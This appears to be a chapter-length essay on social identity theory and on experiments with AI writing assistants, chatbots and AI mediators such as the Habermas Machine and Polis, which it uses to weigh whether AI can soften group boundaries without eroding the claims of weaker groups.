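In 1971, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues showed how little it takes for people to favour their own group. They told schoolboys in Bristol that they had been grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky, but the groups were random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between other boys, identified only by code number and group. Most boys favoured their own group, and they often gave it less money than they could have if this put it further ahead of the other group.

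Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory from results like these. According to the theory, people sort themselves and others into categories, draw part of their identity from the categories they belong to, and want those categories to compare well with others. Psychologists call a person's own group the ingroup and any other group an outgroup. The boys' shared category was a much weaker bond than the collective identity of a social movement, since a boy who liked Klee presumably felt he owed nothing to the others who did.

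Turner later asked which of their many possible categories people use at a given moment. He proposed that they tend to see some individuals as a group when the differences among them look small compared with the differences between them and everyone else. This can be written as a ratio, which he called meta-contrast:

meta-contrast = average difference between groups / average difference within the group

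In the invented town, the ratio for two members of a camp who began 0.2 apart started at 0.40 / 0.20 = 2. Conversation raised it to 0.40 / 0.06, or about 6.7, without AI, but only to 0.27 / 0.06, or 4.5, with it. The AI therefore left the camps less distinct than conversation alone did. Turner also thought that people readily use familiar categories, so Republicans and Democrats might go on seeing each other as opponents after their views on data centres had converged.

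If people favour whoever is in their group, one way to improve relations between groups is to move the boundary. This is the idea behind the common ingroup identity model of Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio. Farmers and commuters in one county could see themselves in any of these ways:

- With separate identities, they are two groups.
- With a common identity, they are all simply residents.
- With a dual identity, they are farmers and commuters who are also fellow residents.

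A common identity can work against the smaller group, even though it sounds the friendliest. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) explains that people often treat the typical features of their own group as the standard for the whole larger group. If most residents are commuters, "what residents want" may turn out to be what commuters want, and a farmer who keeps bringing up his well will seem to be delaying everyone else. Members of minorities tend to prefer a dual identity, which lets them belong to the larger group without giving up the smaller one.

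### Chat rooms that people could leave

In most experiments on AI-assisted conversation, researchers decide in advance who talks to whom. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, let people choose. In July and August 2025, they recruited 557 Americans for 60 online sessions of about nine people each. For each session, they picked the topic on which members' opinions were most evenly spread, such as immigration or gun control, and put people in chat rooms of three or four. After three minutes of discussion, everyone could stay, join another room or open a new one. Each session had four rounds.

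In a third of the sessions, people wrote without help. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages that they could send, edit or ignore. With individual help, the model received only the writer's own stance and was instructed to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". With relational help, it received the stances of everyone in the room and was instructed to acknowledge the other people's points, look for common ground and use a cooperative tone while staying consistent with the writer's view.

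Huq and colleagues measured segregation with stance assortativity, the correlation between the opinions of people who share a room. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean like-minded people are together. Suppose three supporters and three opponents of a data centre, who all hold their views equally strongly, talk in two rooms of three. If each side has its own room, assortativity is 1. If one supporter and one opponent swap places, it falls to −0.33, because most pairs who share a room now disagree.

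| | No help | Individual help | Relational help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages written by AI | none | 45.1% | 37.0% |
| People who never used a suggestion | – | 18.1% | 25.5% |
| Stance assortativity | level or slightly up | no significant difference from no help | down by 0.135 |
| Distance in opinion between rooms | grew | grew almost three times as fast | no significant difference from no help |

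Relational help reduced segregation, but only by about a tenth as much as that single swap would. With individual help, rooms moved further apart in opinion than they did without AI, but assortativity was no higher. Both results could hold if most people stayed in large mixed rooms while a few like-minded people gathered in a small one. People with individual help did end up with more conversation partners, which would fit this explanation. The experiment provides some evidence that individual help drives groups apart, but not that it makes people more segregated overall.

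Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point, so relational help affected which groups formed but hardly changed what people thought. AI help changed where people moved, but not how often. About a third of them left their room after each round, whatever help they had.

The tone of the conversation probably explains much of this. People with relational help sent more positive messages, including those they wrote themselves. Without AI, messages became less positive as the people in a room disagreed more, and relational help weakened this tendency. Rooms with many positive messages later became more mixed. This last link is barely statistically significant (p = 0.043) and is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of help, not the tone.

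People sent 96.3% of the suggestions they used unedited. Most participants used AI for fewer than half of their messages, but those who relied on it more also sent more messages, so a few heavy users could shape the tone of a group's conversation. A resident who never uses an assistant could therefore find a meeting more or less welcoming because her neighbours use one.

In May 2026, Huq and colleagues ran another 20 sessions with 154 people, who received no suggestions but saw a standing reminder to acknowledge others' points and find common ground. The reminder had no detectable effect on segregation. People may find this advice hard to follow in the middle of an argument, while a model can follow it every time. These sessions took place about nine months after the others, so the comparison is not properly randomised.

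The discussion lasted twelve minutes, and the participants were anonymous strangers who lost nothing by changing rooms, whereas someone who leaves a tenants' association over one rude message gives up much more. The individual help was also more combative than an ordinary writing aid, because the model was instructed to avoid seeking compromise.

The friendly messages can also leave out the writer's position. In one example, a participant who opposed stricter immigration rules received a suggested message that put children's safety first and added that "supporting migrants can enrich our community in meaningful ways too". Somebody who disagreed might stay in the conversation after reading this, but the message doesn't mention the rules, so nobody could tell from it what the writer wanted the government to do.

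### Talking about the boundary itself

Jeboda and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change whom people count as belonging to their group. They asked White Americans who were not Latine (a gender-neutral term for people of Latin American origin) to discuss immigration from Latin America with GPT-4o for five rounds. Depending on the condition, the chatbot argued that immigrants and other residents share one American identity, that immigrants can be both Latine and American, or that the groups are separate and hard to reconcile. A control group talked about technology in everyday life.

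The table gives the differences between each condition and the control group, in standard deviations. The four differences larger than 0.2 are statistically significant.

| What the chatbot argued for | Sees two separate groups | Sees a dual identity | Sees one group | Willing to act for immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common identity | −0.32 | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.24 |
| Dual identity | −0.29 | +0.39 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
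| Separate identities | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

The chatbot that argued for a common identity weakened the old boundary but did not reliably lead people to see one shared group. The chatbot that argued for a dual identity was better at getting people to adopt the intended view, perhaps because it requires a smaller change. The chatbot that argued for separate identities had no measurable effect. This is mildly reassuring about the use of chatbots to divide people, although many participants had presumably heard those arguments already.

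Participants could also leave an email address with three organisations that help immigrants. They signed up with an average of 0.30 organisations after the common-identity conversation and 0.31 after the dual-identity one, compared with 0.27 in the control group and 0.17 after the separate-identity conversation. None of these differences was significant, but so few people signed up that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People said they were more willing to act after the common-identity conversation, but the overall test across all four conditions was not significant, so this result is uncertain too.

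The researchers excluded participants who could not say what the chatbot had mainly talked about, which removed a third of the common-identity condition and a quarter of the dual-identity condition. They had already relaxed this check for the common-identity condition, because 65% of participants failed the original version. Many of them thought the chatbot had been arguing for dual identities, though independent coders confirmed that it had followed its instructions. Excluding people for an answer they gave after the conversation partly undoes the random assignment, since those who remained may have been more receptive from the start. The results from the final sample of 658 therefore probably overstate somewhat how well the chatbot worked.

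All the participants belonged to the majority. The experiment did not ask Latine immigrants whether they wanted to join the group on these terms.

### When the wrong person agrees with you

The people who campaigned against data centres in Ohio could work together while keeping their parties. They mainly needed to find out that somebody from the other party agreed with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested how this kind of surprise affected 1,983 Democrats and Republicans. Each participant chose an issue and wrote down their view on it. A GPT-4.1 chatbot then played a Democrat or a Republican and agreed or disagreed with them for up to four exchanges.

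Participants rated both parties from 0 to 100 for warmth. Before the conversation, they rated their own party 47.5 points higher on average. Compared with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their view, this gap shrank by:

- 5.3 points when a chatbot from the other party agreed with them, mostly because they felt warmer towards that party
- 3.1 points when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, mostly because they felt cooler towards their own party

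Participants' views on the issue hardly changed. An organiser who wants a cross-party coalition would much prefer people to warm to the other party than to cool towards their own, because cooling towards their own side doesn't gain them any allies. Agreement from the other party also increased warmth among both Democrats and Republicans, while disagreement from their own party had significant effects only among Democrats.

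When the researchers surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, all but one of the differences had disappeared. The one that remained was a slightly weaker tie to the person's own party. People whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them still saw the party's position as further from their own, by 3.9 points out of 100.

The study had no control group that skipped the conversation, so some of the difference may have come from agreeable own-party chatbots making people more partisan. People also liked the surprising conversations less, so a company that wants users to come back has little reason to offer them. Ordinary assistants also don't present themselves as Republicans. Kim and colleagues see the chatbot mainly as a way to study the effect of surprise, and they suspect the surprise would have to be repeated for the effect to last. A Democrat in Brown County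 who keeps running into Nick Owens, the Republican lawyer fighting the largest sites, gets that repetition without AI.

### How language models write about "us" and "them"

An assistant that drafts a letter about a dispute will often have to write about "us" and "them", and language models tend to write more positively about "us". In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and used a classifier to label each one positive, neutral or negative. Overall, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In text that people had written on the web, the odds were 68% and 69% higher, respectively. The version published in 2025 extends the test to 77 models.

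Some of this may reflect how people use the words. Many company web pages open with "We are", for example, and companies usually describe themselves favorably. But Hu and colleagues found similar results when they took the topic into account, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

The bias depends heavily on training data. When the researchers trained some of the models further on posts by American partisans, the figures rose to 361% and 550%. Removing the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from those posts brought one small model back to roughly its original level or lower. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, also showed less bias. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) reports similar results in Chinese. Sentences about "us" were warmer, and the difference was often smaller in instruction-trained models.

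In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (October 2026) traced much of the bias in four open models to a small set of internal connections. Disrupting those connections reduced the bias but also made the models worse at grammar and at understanding everyday situations, so developers probably can't remove the bias this way without doing other damage. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Llama-3 8B, all far weaker than current assistants.

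In one large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the odds of a negative sentence were 40% higher after "They are" than after "We are" in ChatGPT's writing, and 120% higher in users' writing. An assistant that rewrites a political statement such as "we're paying for their machines" might therefore make it less hostile to "them", even though the assistant has a bias of its own. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models cut pronouns when they edit, which suggests that a rewrite could also remove the distinction between "we" and "they" altogether.

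These tests measure how warmly a model writes about "us", but not who "us" includes. "We residents" excludes the developer, while "our community" could include it. A developer that sponsors the local baseball team would probably be happy with "our community".

### The irony of harmony

Psychologists have good reasons for wanting to soften boundaries between groups. In the 1950s, Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when the groups have equal status and the contact leads them to see their "common interests and common humanity" (quoted in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*). Clochard (2026) combined 61 papers on contact experiments, with more than 30,000 participants in total, and found that contact reduced prejudice by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. Favourable results seemed more likely to have been published, but the average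 effect remained significant after he adjusted for this.

Allport's condition of equal status is often missing when one group has a claim against another. In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) studied contact between groups with unequal power. They randomly assigned people to two groups and gave one the power to divide extra course credits between them. The groups then met and talked about either what they had in common or how they differed. After talking about what they had in common, the weaker group expected a fairer share of the credits. The powerful group also liked the weaker group better, but did not give it a fairer share.

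In a second study, Saguy and colleagues surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those who had more positive contact with Jews tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer were less supportive of changes that would make the two groups more equal. They called this the irony of harmony, meaning that friendlier relations can make a disadvantage easier to overlook, even for the people who suffer from it.

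In their social identity theory, Tajfel and Turner argued that members of a low-status group can try to leave it, find more flattering comparisons for it, or compete with the higher-status group for a better position. They are most likely to compete when they think the boundary between the groups is closed and the difference in status is unfair and could change. A friendly conversation about shared humanity can make the boundary seem open and the other side seem fair, which removes two of the reasons to compete.

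The effect seems to be weak outside the laboratory. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* combined 98 studies with 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. Those with more contact perceived slightly less injustice (r = −0.07) and were slightly less likely to support or join collective action (r = −0.06). These correlations account for about half a percent of the variation between people. In a quarter to a third of the studies, depending on the outcome, the correlation was positive. Contact may not be the cause, because people who feel less wronged may be more willing to mix with the other group.

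Contact can also win a group allies. *Intergroup contact and social change*, by Reimer, Becker and colleagues, reports that earlier research found positive contact can discourage disadvantaged people from acting while encouraging advantaged people to act on their behalf. The higher willingness to act among Jeboda and colleagues' White participants would fit this pattern, if that result holds up. Whether a group gains overall depends on whether its new allies do more for it than its own members stop doing, and on whether allies and members ask for the same things.

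None of the AI experiments tested the irony of harmony, because they measured feelings between parties, mixing between opinions, or the attitudes of a majority. Researchers could repeat the 2009 course-credit study with relational help for both groups, and compare the share of credits the weaker group expects with the share it gets. If AI makes conversations more pleasant than people manage on their own, the gap could well be larger than in the original study.

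### Which boundaries are worth softening

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, found that people felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them after talking to a chatbot that argued against their view while acknowledging it and asking questions. They don't recommend this approach for every dispute. Citing Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor, they note that polarisation can grow because a marginalised group is demanding equal power. In such a case, a fall in polarisation could mean that the group has stopped demanding it.

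It helps to ask who could grant what the group wants. If Republican and Democratic residents of an Ohio county want lower electricity bills or a data centre moved, they need the developer, the utility or the council to act. Neither set of residents can grant these things, so they give up no claim against each other by cooperating. Playing down the party divide therefore has almost no downside for their campaign, though party leaders may disagree.

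The boundary between residents and the developer is different, because the developer can grant or refuse the demand. Warmer feelings towards the developer are worthwhile if they lead to a quieter site or a better offer. If residents become friendlier and the offer stays the same, they lose out, as in the course-credit experiment.

A sharp boundary can also be a mistake. Neighbours who hope for construction work have not raised anybody's bill, and a campaign that treats them as traitors loses people who might have supported conditions on the project. They are the kind of easy target that Gamson warned organisers about.

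An AI intermediary will often be unable to tell these cases apart. The relational help in Huq and colleagues' experiment used people's opinions but not information about who had power over whom. A resident would receive the same conciliatory suggestions whether she was talking to a neighbour or to the developer's representative, unless the chat revealed which it was. She could tell the assistant, but people who send 96% of suggestions unedited may not think to do so.

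The hardest boundaries to judge are those within the coalition. The Black-led groups in Memphis were fighting pollution, while many later opponents elsewhere were worried about their bills. If all of them become "residents against data centres", they have a larger movement, but a deal on electricity prices would satisfy most of its members. The families living with the pollution would then lose their allies without getting cleaner air. A dual identity protects these families better because they can join the larger group and still make their own demand. An assistant drafting a letter for everyone would have to keep that demand in, even if most signatories had never thought of it.

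## AI mediators that write a common position

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an AI system that writes this kind of joint text for people who disagree. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. In caucus mediation, a human mediator meets each party privately before proposing terms to everyone. The Habermas Machine does the same in writing, so the participants never talk to each other.

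### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, gave small groups of British adults questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took a group about 15 minutes:

1. Everyone spends five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
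3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings like ballots in an election.
5. Participants rank the statements that did best, and each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions and critiques and runs another simulated election. Participants rank the results, then choose between the best revised statement and the best original.

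Both models began as copies of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The researchers trained one on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the other on earlier participants' rankings. With this training, the system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only given instructions.

The voting rule matters too, because a language model can easily write near-identical statements that split the vote. Suppose nine neighbours are choosing between a ban on a data centre and two versions of a statement asking the developer to pay for its own power. Five prefer either version to the ban, and four prefer the ban. If each neighbour votes for one favourite and the five split three to two, the ban wins with four votes. If they rank all three options instead, either version beats the ban five to four in a head-to-head comparison. The Habermas Machine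 uses a voting rule that protects against this kind of vote splitting.

However, the second model, not the participants, fills in the ballots in the simulated election. If it predicts a farmer's opinion incorrectly, his ballot will be wrong, and he never sees that ballot. He can still vote against the statements he receives, but he can't vote for any that the system has already discarded.

### What the 2024 experiments found

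To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received some training and a generous bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest win over beginners, though the machine took seconds to write what took people several minutes. Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

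The critiques helped. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers also had the machine write some second-round statements without the critiques. Groups ranked these lower than the statements written with the critiques.

Participants' opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change among another 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

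So reading other people's views was not enough to produce the shift. But these 372 people didn't discuss the issues with each other, which means the experiment never compared the machine with an ordinary conversation. Opinions also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so a good joint statement may have this effect whoever writes it.

In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written. In 60% of rounds, they also said their view had not changed. Perhaps the statement put what they already thought into better words. They may also have begun to adopt the machine's words as their own, as people did with the biased writing assistants.

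To see whether the machine favoured majorities, the researchers placed each text on a scale between the two sides of its question. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and the weight of its opinions rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in those revised after the critiques. However, people moved to the majority side more often than to the minority side. In rounds where the group had started out divided, the majority gained members about 30% of the time and the minority 20% to 26%.

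The last experiment was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and considered nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the way the machine's statements leaned and the way groups shifted, although a test of this size could have missed a small link.

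In all of these experiments, the participants received a question that somebody else had chosen. The researchers used a language model to draft about 5,500 questions and removed any that might provoke offensive comments. A group that is still forming has to work out its own question. People in Ohio had to notice the data centres, connect them with their bills and decide who was on their side before a mediator could have asked them about a ban.

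### Mediators in a continuing discussion

In Dynamic Deliberation, a later system from researchers at Stanford and their colleagues, the AI also helps choose the question. People comment on an issue and vote on each other's comments. Between rounds, the AI writes a statement of what the group seems to agree on, and participants vote on it. The AI then proposes a narrower question for the next round that could extend the agreement. *Beyond Moderation* reports that this led to more nuanced discussions and to outcomes that participants preferred, and that the effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views.

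The experiment lasted only two rounds, and the groups without AI continued with the original question. A new question from anyone might have helped them. Always asking about the area where agreement is emerging also risks redirecting the discussion, because a complaint that only one person has raised may never get its own round. Sarachild took nearly the opposite approach, looking for a common root in conflicting accounts.

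Dynamic Deliberation is part of deliberation.io, an open-source platform that Pei, Enríquez and colleagues (2025) describe in *DELIBERATION.IO*. Organisers can combine Dynamic Deliberation with other modules, such as an AI that questions people about their reasons and a chart of everyone's answers. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that Washington, D.C. used the platform for discussions of AI in education and for a public session on the government's use of AI. The city's technology office concluded from the session that residents wanted AI to help them deal with the government. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, partners in Ghana have also used it.

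Two other experiments tested AI in live group chats, and the results differed. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide money between charities after talking for five minutes. The donations were real, and groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went. Across two studies with 879 people, AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred it, mainly because it felt more inclusive, but participation was as unequal as without it. The AI also shifted the share of money that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points, though the researchers had not planned this analysis.

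Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring task with a correct answer. Each member had some information about the candidates that the others lacked, and going by their own information alone, the three would each have picked a different candidate. An AI that did not know the answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against early agreement. With the AI, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

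The hiring groups needed to pool facts, while the charity groups needed to settle what they cared about. This probably explains part of the difference, although the AI systems and the rules of the discussions also differed. Residents who oppose a data centre face both problems. One may have read the contract, another may have measured the noise, and a third may know what happened to the wells in the next county. An AI facilitator could plausibly help them combine these facts. They would also have to decide whether to demand a ban or cheaper electricity, and that question has no correct answer they could find by pooling what they know.

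*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* describes two experiments on simulated social media. People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments but engaged less with the conversation. Their comments also became more similar to the summary.

One way to limit this is to leave the writing to people. In *Agora* (2026), users draft a compromise policy themselves, and the AI predicts how much support it would get and lets them explore the views of people who disagree. In a trial with 44 students, those who had the full version wrote statements that acknowledged other perspectives more. The trial was small, and the students were practising on other people's disagreements.

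### Finding groups from their votes

Polis, an older open-source platform, can find common ground without a language model. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The Toda Peace Institute lists uses of such deliberative technology from Taiwan to Los Angeles, where it informed the response to the 2025 wildfires. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project used Polis to collect rules for a chatbot from members of the public.

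The votes form a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each statement. In this invented example, six residents vote on four statements about a data centre, with + for agree and − for disagree.

| Resident | Ban the site | Developer pays for its own power | Publish the contract | The jobs are worth some noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | − |
| B | + | + | + | − |
| C | + | − | + | − |
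| D | − | + | + | + |
| E | − | + | + | + |
| F | − | + | − | + |

Polis treats each row as a point in space, with one dimension for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis to reduce the dimensions to two, keeping people who voted alike close together, and k-means clustering to group nearby points. Here, A, B and C would form one cluster and D, E and F another. The software needs no data on who is a farmer or a Republican, so it can find a division that nobody has named.

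It scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each cluster that agrees with it:

consensus score = share agreeing in cluster 1 × share agreeing in cluster 2 × …

The ban scores 1 × 0 = 0. Making the developer pay for its own power scores 2/3 × 1, or about 0.67, and so does publishing the contract. (In practice, Polis adds one vote for and one against to each cluster's count, so that three votes do not look like certainty.)

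Polis multiplies a statement's support in each cluster, so a statement that one side dislikes gets a low score. A statement with 90% support in one cluster and 20% in the other scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while one with 60% in both scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the first cluster contains 80 of 100 voters, the first statement has 76% support overall and the second has 60%. The first would do better in a referendum, but Polis gives the second twice the score, which protects the small cluster from the large one. However, a statement with 90% support in the first cluster and 40% in the second also scores 0.36, even though most of the second cluster does not agree with it.

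The clusters come only from votes on statements that people have put forward. If nobody had proposed the ban or mentioned the jobs, the table would lose its first and last columns. A, B, D and E would then have identical votes, and the two camps would disappear even though nobody had changed their mind.

Participants can add the missing statements themselves. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) calls this an explicit goal of such platforms, although organisers may supply a few statements to start with. But participants can only add a statement if someone can put the problem into words. Carmita Wood, for example, could hardly have submitted a statement about sexual harassment before the women who took up her case came up with the phrase.

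### Groups that have to keep meeting

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think that much of the research on AI and democracy misunderstands how people come to want things. It concentrates on collecting opinions that individuals already hold, or on bringing strangers together for a short, reasoned discussion. They argue that people instead form their interests as members of groups, by negotiating repeatedly with people they will have to deal with again. These groups are publics in Dewey's sense, and they last because what their members want and what the group stands for shape each other.

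One of their examples is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota. Its members include a coalition of 46 Muslim centres and organisations, about 500 childcare centres, churches, Black barbershops and white working-class people in rural areas. In 2022, ISAIAH was preparing a campaign for a package of social legislation when the US Supreme Court's *Dobbs* ruling ended the constitutional right to abortion. The progressive Christians were furious, but the Muslim coalition, the barbershops and some of the rural members supported it.

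Doran Schrantz, then ISAIAH's executive director, brought leaders from all these groups together to decide whether the coalition could survive. Some suburban white women felt the coalition was now stopping them from acting on their own interests. After difficult discussions, the leaders restated their shared goals, negotiated where each group could pursue its own goals, and stayed together. In 2023, the wider coalition that ISAIAH belonged to won the legislation, with a state senate majority of one vote.

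Schrantz credits years of practice. ISAIAH's organisers meet for four hours every other Monday, about 100 hours a year, and representatives of each group meet for another three hours a month. The Habermas Machine could have written a statement on *Dobbs* in seconds, perhaps one everybody could sign, but these leaders had to decide what they owed each other and trust one another to keep to it.

Farrell and Han take their other example from *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson's book about the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys to patients in the United States. The algorithm weighs factors such as age and medical history, and the result can determine who lives. Doctors and scientists dominated the argument over it at first, but later had to share it with patients and donor families, who had different ideas of fairness. Robinson describes the competing ideals as irreconcilable.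 Reaching a compromise took a decade, and not everyone was happy with it, but most of those involved could accept it. Farrell and Han argue that the people involved became a public by working through these differences together for so long.

Other critics object more narrowly to calling the Habermas Machine's process deliberation. A commentary in *Communications of the ACM* argues that the term should not apply to finding consensus automatically, without people interacting. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want discussion organised around reaching consensus. AI-supported discussion doesn't have to aim for consensus. On the Stanford platform described in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), groups of eight to 15 people speak to each other without being asked to agree.

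Farrell and Han's objection goes further, because it would still apply if the strangers talked for an afternoon and then went home. The objection is a little unfair to the Habermas Machine, which changed people's opinions as well as collecting them. But an eight-point rise in agreement among people who will never meet is weak evidence that they would support each other if doing so required sacrifices.

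Farrell and Han's own evidence also has gaps. Both examples are successes, and most of the story of ISAIAH comes from the person who ran it. Other coalitions may have met just as often and still split over *Dobbs*. Benford made the same complaint about research on framing. Farrell and Han also say that they have exaggerated the contrast with their opponents to make it clearer, and that strong publics can be dangerous, as in Weimar Germany, where civic associations helped the Nazis to power.

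### In defence of AI mediation

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues give the fullest defence of systems like the Habermas Machine, which several of them built. They begin with the same dispute over kidneys. They also admire the result, but they say it took 20 years to reach and call this the only serious limitation. Patients needed kidneys throughout those years, so a faster process that reached the same rule would have been much better for them. Farrell and Han would doubt that people could reach such a rule, or accept it, without the years of argument.

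The defence draws on a problem described by the political scientist James Fishkin. Broad participation, careful deliberation and political equality are all desirable in a democracy, but it is hard to have all three. Elections give everybody an equal vote but involve little deliberation. Citizens' assemblies provide equality and deliberation, but only for the few people who attend. Online forums let many people discuss an issue, but organised interests can dominate them.

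Tessler, Evans and colleagues argue that no human mediator could combine a thousand opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten and having the machine write a statement for each table. The machine would then combine these statements in sets of ten, and combine the ten results into one. Residents could check the statements at each level, which would be difficult if a single model processed all the opinions at once.

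A minority's concerns could easily be lost as statements are merged. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 residents depend on wells and that the organisers assign tables at random. About 60 of the 100 tables would have no well owner, and most of the others would have exactly one. A lone well owner could write a critique and might get a sentence into the table's statement, but two more rounds of merging could then remove it. Seating the well owners together at five tables would give them statements of their own, but the organisers would have to know already that well owners were a group.

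The machine combines participants' predicted rankings using an explicit voting rule, which designers can inspect and change to give minorities more weight. Human mediators rarely write down whose opinion they are favouring. But an explicit rule is only fair if the predicted rankings are accurate for everyone, and the predictions might be wrong for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing participants the model's prediction of how they would vote and letting them correct it.

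They admit that the original machine did not check facts, so a false belief shared by everyone in a group could appear in the joint statement. They propose adding an assistant that uses vetted sources to answer questions and helps people express their views before the group begins, but they warn that it could steer people towards a particular conclusion.

The strongest part of their reply is that slow processes favour people with time, money and a good organiser. A nurse who works nights cannot spend three hours a month on coalition meetings, but she could write a paragraph on her phone. Most people affected by a policy never attend the meetings where others negotiate it. Their lack of influence has to be weighed against the trust that regular members build up.

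Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise and reject, and don't claim that a statement replaces those meetings. A statement could simply record what a group agrees on and where it still differs. The researchers also accept that people who have not built trust may not carry out a policy they supported in principle, and that nobody knows whether participants would be honest with the machine if real power were at stake. For example, a participant who learned how the machine weighs critiques could exaggerate her own.

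Farrell and Han concede that the Habermas Machine is "something genuinely new in the world" and that it might help identify common purpose within a group whose members have strong interests of their own. They also ask whether an AI that openly took one side might be more useful to such a group than one that looked for common ground.

ISAIAH's organisers could use a mediator this way between their Monday meetings. Each constituency could criticise a draft privately, and the organisers would arrive knowing what each one objected to. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system with a similar role, which interviews one party to a dispute and writes a report for a human mediator to review before running the joint session. The paper warns that the report may misrepresent what the party wants, and that an AI which has heard only one side cannot spot trades that depend on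 what the other side would accept.

This compromise works less well if members come to understand one another by arguing over the draft. Hanisch's group might have accepted a machine's statement on the first evening and never reached its eventual analysis.

### What would settle the disagreement

Most experiments on AI mediators measure whether people like the joint statement and whether they agree more at the end of the session. Both sides could accept these results and still disagree, because Farrell and Han are interested in what happens months later, when the group comes under pressure.

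The closest existing evidence comes from *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), in which all 181 participants saw decisions go against their preferences. An AI interviewed people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. Participants could then explore a chart of where others stood on a policy and listen to them describe their experiences. Those who used the chart found the decisions more legitimate and trusted the others more, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with them. A coalition holds together in large part because its members accept defeats, but they also have to want to come back for the next meeting.

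*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) looks past the session itself by asking whether automated deliberation can make people more deliberative voters. To test Farrell and Han's argument, researchers would need to follow groups whose members have something to lose together. They could recruit several dozen residents' campaigns and randomly assign each to one of three arrangements:

- An AI mediator writes the joint demands, and members hold no extra meetings.
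- Members meet regularly without AI.
- Members meet regularly and use the mediator to prepare drafts.

All the campaigns should spend the same number of hours on this. Otherwise, the meetings might do better only because people had put more time into them. The researchers would record how strongly members endorsed their first joint demand, then wait for an offer that suited some members better than others. In a data-centre campaign, this could be an electricity discount that did nothing about pollution.

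If Farrell and Han are right, the campaigns that met should hold together better, even where members had been less enthusiastic about the first demand. If a well-drafted common position matters more than meeting, strong initial support for it should predict which campaigns survive, whether or not their members met. The third arrangement would show whether a mediator saves a group from tedious drafting or removes conversations it needed. It would also be worth checking whether members can explain why their allies want what they want, since people can sign a fair statement of everyone's views without remembering any of them.

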